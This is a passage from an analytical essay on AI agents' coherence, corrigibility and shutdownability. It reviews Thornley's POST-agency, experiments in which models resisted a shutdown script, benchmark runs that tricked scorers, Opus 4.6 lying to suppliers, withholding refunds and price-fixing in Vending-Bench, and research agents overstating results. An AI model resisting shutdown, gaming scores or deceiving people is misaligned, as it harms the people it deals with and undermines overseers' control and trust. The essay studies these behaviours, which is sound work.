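where *V* is the value of a plan's result. There are many ways to get rich, and few of the best involve murder, so this difference is usually zero or close to it. An agent that had only the rule would have a long list of permitted plans and no reason to choose one that works.

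Someone who refuses to put any price on a murder also violates continuity, one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because no gamble between $2 and committing a murder could ever beat a certain $1. This person can still avoid every dominated strategy, by choosing the most profitable plan that involves no murder. (The rule has to concern what the person deliberately does. If it covered every tiny chance that an action might lead to somebody's death, it would forbid driving to work.)

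In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Byrnes explained how one agent could have both preferences about future states and other kinds of preferences. Preferences about future states depend on what the world is like after a course of action is over, ideally long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens during the course of action.

Byrnes then sketches an AI that scores every plan on how well it fits each of two ideas, that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips and that humans will remain in control. It combines the scores and picks a plan that does well on both. "Remain in control" describes the whole period, so no ranking of final states can express it. If the second idea were instead that humans will *end up* in control, the AI could take control from people, make its paperclips and hand control back afterwards.

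Byrnes suggests that the AI could combine the marks using a weighted average or something more complicated. In a plain average, enough paperclips can outweigh any loss of control, unless the paperclip mark is capped. Requiring a minimum mark for control would prevent this, and would work like the rule against murder.

Byrnes argues that such an AI would judge a plan to remove its own rule by its current preferences, and that the plan would score terribly on keeping humans in control. This is a good argument if the AI is deliberately planning the change, but it does not cover an AI that changes itself by accident, as Byrnes admits, or one whose idea of "control" stops making sense in a strange new situation.

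Rules about which methods an AI may use come under pressure whenever a forbidden method works best. Byrnes grants that an AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about human control. faul_sname saw an opposing pressure, since agents known to do anything to reach their goals will have trouble finding others to cooperate with. Gillen expected this too, but added that it seems easy and useful to learn slightly different rules, such as being honest unless you can definitely get away with a lie. An AI with that rule would keep others' cooperation for as long as they couldn't tell it from an honest one.

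faul_sname and Gillen did not settle how much control developers have over which rule an AI learns. faul_sname thought developers had a lot and would have more, because simple methods such as training on human ratings kept working better than anyone had reason to expect. Gillen disagreed because he thought systems as able as human researchers would differ from current ones in ways that make the past success of these methods a poor guide.

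### Stopping on time

Switching an AI off is a hard case for rules about method. Suppose an AI prefers histories in which it turns off if someone presses the switch and keeps running if nobody does. A commenter under Byrnes's post pointed out that this AI has an incentive to manipulate the person with the switch. The AI would still be following the rule if it talked that person out of pressing the switch.

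Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes to remove the incentive by giving agents the kind of gap in preferences that he had earlier defended against coherence arguments. He calls an agent's whole possible life a trajectory, and measures its length by the number of steps before shutdown. The agent may prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, for example because it earns its user more money, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however much more one earns.

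Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose that option, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. If the agent were exactly indifferent about when it was shut down, an extra dollar for running longer would give it a reason to resist. With a gap, it would still lack a preference after the dollar was added, as in the example of the egg and the wedding album.

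With some further conditions, Thornley proves that such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. An ordinary maximiser gives an action *X* the score

∑ P(*l* | *X*) × *u*ₗ(*X*),

where *l* runs over the possible lengths and *u*ₗ(*X*) is the expected utility of *X* if the agent lasts exactly *l* steps. Thornley's agent leaves out the probabilities and uses

∑ *u*ₗ(*X*).

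Suppose people plan to switch off an AI tonight. If it works normally, it earns its user $1 today and has a 10% chance of surviving to earn $2 tomorrow. If it spends the day resisting the shutdown, it earns nothing today but has a 90% chance of surviving to earn the $2. An ordinary maximiser expects $1.20 from working normally and $1.80 from resisting, so it resists. Thornley's agent considers each possible lifespan separately, then adds the results. If it lasts one day, working normally earns $1 and resisting earns nothing. If it lasts two days, working normally earns $3 and resisting earns $2. The totals are $4 for working normally and $2 for resisting, so it works normally.

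This agent can still invest. In Thornley's example, one action adds $1 to the user's account now and nothing later, while another adds nothing now and $3 later if the agent is still running. The agent adds the amount the user would have after an early shutdown to the amount after a later one. This gives $2 for the first action and $3 for the second, so the agent invests. That is sensible when the chance of an early shutdown is 1%, as in the example. But the agent would also invest if the chance were 99%, when investing would earn three cents on average and taking the money now would earn a dollar. The agent also wouldn't pay a small bill just to keep its own server running, so somebody else would have to pay it.

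Thornley discusses a few cases in which his agent might still interfere with its own shutdown. For example, it could build a factory on top of its off switch because that was the most convenient site. Since the agent would not be trying to keep anyone from using the switch, Thornley's remedy is to have several switches in different places.

So far, the tests relevant to usefulness have been small. In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins on a grid, where reaching a button made the game longer. The training reduced an agent's reward if it kept choosing games of the same length. Thorstad reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that the agents scored close to the maximum both for usefulness and for showing no tendency towards longer or shorter games.

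Thorstad, a philosopher, objects to how Cullen and colleagues measured usefulness. They compared each agent only with the best possible agent in a game of the same length. Suppose an agent could collect one coin in a short game or a hundred in a long one. If it plays each length half the time and misses no coins, it gets a perfect usefulness score but averages 50.5 coins, while an agent that always chose the long game would collect 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

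Thornley has a partial answer. In the real world, hardly any action fixes exactly how long an agent will run, so his agent would compare totals instead of choosing a length at random. It would still refuse to give up anything to run longer, which is a loss if staying in operation is part of the job but hardly matters if the customer decides when the job ends.

Thorstad suggests conditional preferences, giving the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up but drops it when told to. An AI could likewise prefer to keep working unless someone asks it to stop. This is simpler than Thornley's proposal and sacrifices less performance, but it needs something extra to deal with an AI that avoids being asked, like a dog that learns to eat behind the sofa, where nobody will see it and give the order.

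### A project, a business and a discovery

How much these limits reduce an AI's usefulness depends on the task. Suppose one customer tells an AI to finish a software project, another tells it to run a business at a profit, and a third tells it to find something new.

The software project is the best case for bounded competence. It has a natural end, when the program works and the customer accepts it. The customer can list the files the AI may change and the tools it may use, and can say what an extra hour of checking is worth. Once the AI has delivered the program, the order gives it no reason to keep running or to keep control of any computers.

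Running a business at a profit has no such stopping point. If an hour of the AI's time costs $20 and brings in $30, the next hour is worth buying, and so is every hour after that until an hour brings in less than it costs. More capital will often bring in more profit, and an AI that is still running next year can earn next year's profit too. Everything that would be a waste of time for a translator is useful here. Drexler recognises this and expects organisations that use AI services to pursue resources and their own survival eagerly. He warns that broad understanding applied to "unconstrained profit maximization by autonomous corporations" could create enormous risks.

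An owner could restore some limits by dividing the job into quarters, each with a fixed budget and a review at the end. But an AI judged on this quarter's profit will not spend $1,000 now to earn $3,000 next quarter. If the owner instead scores the estimated value of the business, the AI has a reason to invest, but also a reason to inflate the estimate. The score would then depend on the distant future again, even though the run still ends after three months.

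It would be safer for the owner to decide on the investments at each review. The AI would list the options with their likely costs and returns, then spend the next quarter carrying out the owner's choice. This would keep the long-term goal with a person, but it would take up that person's time, and any opportunity that couldn't wait for the review would be lost.

The task of finding something new is harder to limit. The customer can't say in advance what success would be, because a customer who could describe the discovery would already have made most of it. Proving a particular conjecture is an exception, because a computer can check the proof and the job has a natural end, like the software project. In an open-ended search, the customer also can't list the subjects the AI will need or foresee every method that should be forbidden. Soares has described an AI with the task of curing cancer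 without harming the patient. Those instructions don't rule out stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people to experiment on.

A budget can give an open-ended task a stopping point. The AI can complete an order such as "Spend 1,000 hours on this and report the best thing you find," though it may stop shortly before it would have made a discovery. The order leaves "best" undefined, so somebody has to judge the report.

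Drexler answers Soares by dividing the roles. In biomedical research, some people develop techniques, others run experiments or model biological systems, and others decide which projects to fund. Reviewers criticise the results, and regulators can forbid a trial. AI systems could take over much of this work without any one of them having the goal of curing cancer, and people would still oversee the spending, the experiments on living subjects and the treatment of patients.

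Dividing research this way works best for the parts that people can describe separately. Somebody still has to notice that a strange result in one laboratory explains a failure in another, and the more of that coordination an AI does, the wider its task becomes. The AI systems doing the work also have to differ from one another. Drexler argues that many systems with different histories, information and objectives will find it hard to deceive people together. If a developer fills every role with copies of the same model, the reviewer will have much the same training as the experimenter and may make the same mistakes, which makes it a weaker check.

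### Resources, interruptions and side effects

Even a small job has subtasks, and a subtask can create needs that the job's instructions don't cover. A program that must finish by Friday, for example, would benefit from more computers, and it won't finish if someone switches it off on Wednesday. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky warns that becoming more effective is useful "in all sorts of places", so developers would have to remove the incentive to become more effective in all of them.

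Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish tested whether an unfinished task makes models resist interruption. As Thorstad recounts, they gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. The most capable models in the test, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

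An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that allowing shutdown took priority over all other instructions, it still resisted 2% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions included how to shut down or the reason for the shutdown.

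These results support the worry about subtasks, because nobody had asked the models to stay running, only to solve problems. They also suggest that making stopping part of the instructions can address the worry, since clearer instructions eliminated most of the resistance. Thorstad adds that this was a single task in which continuing did no significant harm, so we can learn little from it about what an AI would do if the stakes were high.

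In a more theoretical version of the worry, Alexander Turner and colleagues have proved theorems which suggest that many possible goals would give an agent reason to avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that we can infer little about how an agent will behave from what happens under most variations of its goals. Developers don't pick goals at random, and customers favour AI that stops on request, at least when they can see whether it does.

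Side effects are harder to deal with, because a limit on the task doesn't limit what happens outside it. One answer is to charge the AI for its effects, so that a plan scores

result − *k* × impact.

If *k* is too small, the AI ignores the penalty, and if *k* is too large, it does nothing. Measuring impact is also difficult. In the exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that a naive version could lead an AI to use the whole universe to minimise its impact. He hoped instead for an AI that avoids needless effects and tells its user about the large ones it expects.

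Penalizing large effects could work well for a software project, which should change very little apart from the program. But a successful business has large effects because it wins customers from its rivals, and a cure for cancer would change millions of lives. A penalty on the size of effects can't separate the ones people want from the ones they don't. Drexler proposes that AI use the huge amount people have written about one another's behaviour to learn to predict what they approve of. He thinks the criteria may be fairly simple for self-driving cars but could be intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs.

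Competitors may also drop the limits. Drexler replies that competition pushes people to give up control mainly where speed matters, as in missile defence or high-frequency trading. Long-term strategy leaves time to think, and an AI that could make excellent decisions could instead offer a person excellent options. People can also take years to write a plan that includes very fast responses, as in American nuclear strategy.

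That reply is convincing for a company's few large decisions, but less so for the thousands of small ones, such as prices and stock orders, where waiting for approval costs money every day and small choices can add up to a strategy that nobody chose. Owners can hand over the small decisions within a budget and keep the large ones for the review. The law and customers will help enforce some limits, such as a ban on stealing. But a company that skips its reviews saves money immediately, and the people harmed by an unnoticed side effect may never have been its customers, so they can't punish it by buying from someone else.

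## Results on long projects, running a business and research

An AI that fails at a job may have lacked the skill or may have worked against itself, and only the latter counts against its coherence. For example, a programmer who can't find a bug lacks skill, but one who fixes it and then sends the customer the old version has wasted their own work, which a quick check would have prevented. So for any failure, we should ask whether the AI knew of, or could easily have found, an option that was better by the customer's score.

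In 2025 and 2026, AI systems' failures on software projects with a clear endpoint seem to come mostly from a lack of skill, while many of their failures in business and open-ended research look self-defeating.

### Time horizons

The benchmark that Ruthenis cited, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long a human expert needs for a task. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. (The AI itself is usually several times faster than the expert when it succeeds, so the horizon is not the length of time it can work alone.)

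METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the expert's time, *H* is the 50% horizon and *b* describes how steeply success falls with length, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵇ).

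In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours and their 80% horizon at about an hour and a half, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. With these figures, *b* is about 2/3 and the curve gives a 96-hour task a 20% chance of success. Under the constant risk that Ord first proposed, the chance would be about 0.4%. The 20% is only an illustration, because METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. But this slow decline fits Zhao's point about tasks of mixed difficulty.

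Repeated runs point the same way. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had been a coin toss, six runs would have come out all alike on only about 3% of tasks. Most of GPT-5's failures therefore came from particular tasks that it couldn't do, which looks like lack of skill. (This isn't conclusive, because an AI that always skipped the same easy check would also keep failing the same tasks.)

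The tasks test whether an AI can make its steps fit together. METR would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one in an hour. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

The time horizons of AI models have grown quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes and that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. By March, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements and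 added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR had measured how long people took for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set, and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, but that no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Difficulty for AI also rises unevenly with task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally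 hard for AI, so extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

Some of the successes are also suspect. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs counted as successes on tasks of over eight hours to be illegitimate. A run that tricks the scoring program is coherent about the wrong result, because it is not self-defeating by that program's score and may take a good deal of organised effort.

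Performance drops when the work comes from an office instead of a test set. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, used internal data that OpenAI and Google had published to compare the two. The 80% horizon on real tasks was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI, in Faisal's summary. In Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for comparable models are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. One objection that Naam takes up is that some of the tasks may have been impossible, which would make the AI look worse than it is. But the research group Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when it gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None of them met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How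 good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

I would expect much of this gap even from a perfectly coherent AI.

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most office work depends on earlier conversations and on knowing what colleagues will accept. A new employee without that background fails because they lack information.

A long time horizon is good evidence that a model is coherent within a run, at least for tasks with a clear end point, but very weak evidence about its goals across runs. Each run starts afresh with the target stated in the instructions, so a model whose only goal was to follow its current instructions could score as well as one with a lasting preference for working software.

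### When a model reads its own mistakes

In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, models couldn't fail for lack of knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first step right, but their accuracy fell over the following turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns.

Part of the decline could have come from the growing length of the text. To check whether length explained all of it, the researchers varied the share of planted errors and compared accuracy at the same late turn. Earlier mistakes still made later ones more likely, and using larger models didn't fix this.

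GPT-5 is one of the reasoning models that largely avoid copying their own mistakes, and it could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single reply. This fits the argument from usefulness fairly well, because such copying spoils long jobs and developers had trained these models to get hard problems right.

### A simulated vending machine

Running a business is a harder test than keeping a running total, because the AI has to make its own plan. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, simulated a vending machine business. The AI starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee for its machine. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, fill the machine and set prices. Each job is easy, but a run can last 2,000 messages and take more than 20 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. The score is the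 AI's cash plus the value of its unsold stock.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average of about $2,218 over five runs. A person who tried the simulation a single time ended with $844. But in its worst run Sonnet sold nothing and ended with $476, and every model in the study had runs in which it stopped managing the business properly.

In one failed run, Sonnet assumed that an order had arrived because the delivery date had come. It tried to fill the machine with goods that hadn't arrived, and eventually decided to close the business, which the simulation didn't allow. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime.

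Much of this makes sense for someone who believes the business has closed, but it was self-defeating because the score was in dollars. Sonnet could have checked the storeroom or waited for the delivery for a few dollars at most, and its other runs show that it knew how to sell snacks. Backlund and Petersson also found no clear relation between when runs failed and when the model's working memory filled up, so the failure wasn't simply a matter of running out of memory.

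Sonnet failed to return to its target, which Soares considers essential to long tasks. After a minor setback, it turned to getting the charges stopped and never went back to selling snacks. Evidently, a model can stop acting on an instruction even when the instruction stays in view for the whole run.

Andon Labs released a harder version, Vending-Bench 2, in November 2025. The AI again starts with $500 but runs the business for a simulated year, dealing with suppliers who overcharge, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 that month, and Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Much of the shortfall may come from lack of skill rather than incoherence, since an AI can fail to think of pressing a supplier for a much lower price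 without working against itself.

Opus 4.6 also cheated people. Its instructions had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. Andon Labs reported that the model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay, and that it lied to suppliers to get better prices. In a version of the test where several AIs compete, it organised price-fixing with its rivals.

If only the bank balance counts, withholding a refund is efficient unless it drives customers away. We should therefore expect this misconduct from an AI that has become more coherent about an outcome that doesn't include honesty. Opus 4.6's success was bad for everyone except the owner of the machine, who was the one hurt by Sonnet's collapse.

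These results don't show that Opus 4.6 has money as a goal of its own, because it was instructed to pursue money. Christiano's test would be to change the request, for example by giving the model the same machine but scoring it on how many customers leave satisfied. If it still cheated customers to increase its balance, it would be pursuing something it wasn't instructed to pursue. Even that result would need careful interpretation, because Andon Labs saw signs that the model had identified its setting as a simulation, where no real customers lose refunds.

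### A real shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a version with real goods and real money. For about a month that spring, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

Claudius lost money on tungsten cubes, which had become popular with the staff, because it quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

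Claudius's discounts are a clearer case of an agent working against its own goal. It gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Lack of knowledge can't explain this, because Claudius had just stated the reason to stop.

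Grace's gym program behaves in much the same way, with several real preferences that determine what it does at different times. Anthropic suspected that Claudius gave in to customers so readily because it had been trained to be a helpful assistant. A wish to please customers would conflict with a wish to make a profit, and pleasing the customer was usually more pressing.

Grace expected makers to reform an agent like this, and they did. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on newer models and had better tools for tracking stock and costs. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before giving a customer a quote.

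A second AI agent in the role of chief executive helped much less. It was supposed to impose discipline, but it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, and the two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". The chief executive was another Claude model, so it probably had the same tendency to please, which a checklist does not have.

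The shop became more coherent about profit, but much of the improvement came from the scaffold, so the better accounts don't show that the model itself had come to favour profit. Without the checklist and the cost records, the same model might well start giving away tungsten again.

### Research without an answer key

Open-ended research often has no number, like a shop's bank balance, that shows when things are going wrong. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues still found a way to grade it.

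In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked each paper's own authors to review the agents' work. Human authors had submitted both papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the questions. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to AI models, further credit for computing, and access to the web.

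The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers scored their papers as clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. This could have lowered the scores somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain results this poor.

Some of the faults look like lack of skill or judgement. The agents proposed ideas close to the human authors' own, but then rejected them based on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand. They presented these weak negative results as substantial findings. Researchers learn in their training how much evidence a good conference expects, and the agents seem not to have known this.

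Other failures are harder to excuse. Both agents stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent and hours remaining, although they could monitor their spending and had instructions encouraging them to use what was left. They had also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the points that the human authors later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings.

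Stopping early is sensible if more work wouldn't help. But here the agents' own reviewers had told them the paper wasn't good enough, the money had no other use in the project, and better experiments were an obvious thing to try. Trying and failing wouldn't have lowered the agents' score on the measure they had been given.

The clearest example is that the agents had strict length limits and exceeded them, so both papers would have failed the conference's technical requirements whatever their merits. Six days of work ended in a paper that couldn't have been accepted. Cutting text is among the things language models do best, and the edit would have taken minutes.

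Both agents also gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, then stuck with an unpromising approach through repeated bad reviews without fundamentally changing it. This is almost the opposite of Sonnet's collapse with the vending machine, when it dropped its task after a small setback. Persistence is evidently not enough for coherence, since an agent can persist with a method that no longer serves the result.

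To check whether the scaffold caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in the scaffold that OpenAI makes for its own models. Nearly all the same failures appeared.

*ResearchGym* (2026), an earlier benchmark, suggests that some agents have more ability than they reliably use. It found similar impatience, poor use of time and money, and overconfidence in weak ideas. But in one run, an agent beat the published solution to a problem from a paper that another leading conference had highlighted. This suggests the agent has at least some of the necessary skill, though it may have been lucky in its first idea.

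In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI set a narrower task, asking models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already seen the human method.

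Low scores on that task are mostly evidence about inventiveness, since looking hard for a new idea and not finding one isn't self-defeating. The models' written reports are more worrying because they overstated the results. A misleading report may cause a customer who wants a better training method to stop searching too soon, yet it could be very effective for a system whose training had rewarded reports that graders liked.

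An AI can also be consistent about a measure that the customer wouldn't have chosen. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to concentrate on. The model had to work out for itself the function *Z*, which picks out the result that the user scores, and it got *Z* wrong.

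METR's later work shows the same gap. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its staff to use, the staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models have made some progress on this task. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model from a year earlier had been clearly below it.

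This pattern is roughly what we should expect from the argument from usefulness. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and a program is much easier to score than a research direction. Developers can train away behaviour that works against a result they can measure. Otherwise, an agent may leave $1,500 unspent and a paper over length without training ever having penalised such behaviour. So far, the argument's conclusion therefore holds more weakly for open-ended discovery than for software.

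### A proof that a computer can check

AI has made its most impressive research discoveries in mathematics, where results are easiest to check. On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, as Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). A team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems.

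The conjecture concerns class groups, which measure how far a number system departs from the rule that every number has only one factorisation into primes. In a system that includes √−5, for instance, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down further. In the 1980s, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each possible class group should occur.

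A proof like this requires many steps to fit together, and one false step can ruin it, so it is strong evidence that the whole system can stay coherent about a difficult result. It doesn't show that the agents wasted little effort, because if a checker catches every false step, agents can try hundreds of approaches that fail, or even undo one another's work, without making the final proof any worse.

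Pagano's part matters for the same reason, because a guide can keep a group of agents on the problem and turn them away from an approach that isn't working, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed to do for themselves. To the extent that Pagano did this, the coherence belonged to the mathematician and the agents together, as it did to the railway company as a whole. An agent in such a project doesn't need to keep caring about class groups once its own part is done.

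## The dispute over whether abler models are more coherent

AI systems stay coherent over long tasks much better than they used to, which suggests that abler systems are more coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the machine-learning researcher whose doubts prompted the 2023 reply about intelligence multiplied by coherence, expected the opposite. According to his hot mess theory, the more intelligent something is, the less its behaviour looks like the pursuit of a single goal. If that holds for tasks as well as for goals in general, the argument from usefulness has a serious problem, because making models more intelligent would also make them worse at what customers want.

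### Sixty entities and eleven judges

Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory in 2023 with a survey, which Hägele, Gema and colleagues describe again in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). Four people listed 60 entities in total, with one person each covering AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing the theory. Among living creatures, AI models and organisations alike, those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent.

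Eleven judges is a very small sample, and they disagreed widely about coherence, though much less about intelligence. Their instructions also had them consider together how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. Any behaviour fits some utility function, as Shah's twitching robot showed, so the judges were probably rating how easily they could think of a simple one. A thermostat does very well by that standard, while Google does badly. Only the last question is close to coherence in the sense of avoiding needless losses.

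The choice of institutions may account for part of the result. An institution can become well known by being clever or by being well organised, and one that is neither is rarely listed. Among well-known institutions, the two qualities would then seem to trade off even if they were unrelated among institutions in general.

Other critics accepted the rankings but denied that they were reassuring. One retold the argument from the point of view of an amoeba, which is far more consistent than a person but still dies when the person pours bleach down the drain. On this view, an agent's inconsistency matters less than how much it can get done despite it. Customers judge AI in the same way. Somebody who needs to search the web will use Google rather than a thermostat, even though the thermostat sticks to its purpose more consistently.

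### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein is also one of the authors of *The Hot Mess of AI*, which measures AI models' mistakes instead of collecting opinions about them. Hägele and colleagues gave each model the same question or task at least 30 times. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a bias. If its answers scatter, it has variance. Together these make up the whole error:

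error = bias² + variance.

The score they report, which they now call error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error.

A score of 0 means that the model always fails in the same way, and a score of 1 means that its failures follow no consistent pattern. Two invented models show how the score can behave:

| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
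|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Better model | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

The better model has a quarter of the weaker one's error. Its error-incoherence is more than three times as high only because its squared bias is 93% lower, while its variance is 20% lower. Error-incoherence can therefore rise even when both bias and variance fall.

On a single programming test, a model's error-incoherence equals its pass rate, so the score rises as the model improves. If the model's code passes the test in a fraction *q* of its attempts, the error is 1 − *q*, the squared bias is (1 − *q*)² and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*). Dividing the variance by the error gives *q*. A model that improves from passing half the time to passing 90% of the time therefore goes from 0.5 to 0.9. Hägele and colleagues add up the variance and the error over many tasks before dividing,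 so tests that the model never passes lower the total score, and tests that it always passes have no effect.

The main models were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They answered multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), fixed bugs in real software (SWE-bench), and answered questions on topics such as their own survival. On one question about disconnection, which Hägele and colleagues chose as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every sample.

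The most robust finding is that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Because harder questions take longer, Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Both halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were considerably more scattered. One critic suggested an explanation that has nothing to do with the models. A long argument can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one can, so attempts with long arguments would end in a wider range of answers.

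The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on every group of MMLU questions. As the models grew, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions and rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions also tended to rise with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that a model learns the right target before it learns to reach it reliably.

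Averaging *E* independent answers to the same question cuts the variance to 1/*E* of its original value and leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging ten answers from the weaker model in the table would leave a variance of 0.01 in an error of 0.31, a score of about 0.03. The million-step puzzle solution used a similar method, choosing each move by vote. Hägele and colleagues warn that an agent acting in the world often can't try again, because its first attempt has already changed the situation.

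They concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### The critics and the revision

The most detailed criticism came from RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. RobertM argued that the paper switched between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word, and that its conclusions about safety depended on the ordinary meaning. By the technical definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost totally incoherent, though it hardly ever goes wrong, while a broken model that gives the same output for every input is perfectly coherent.

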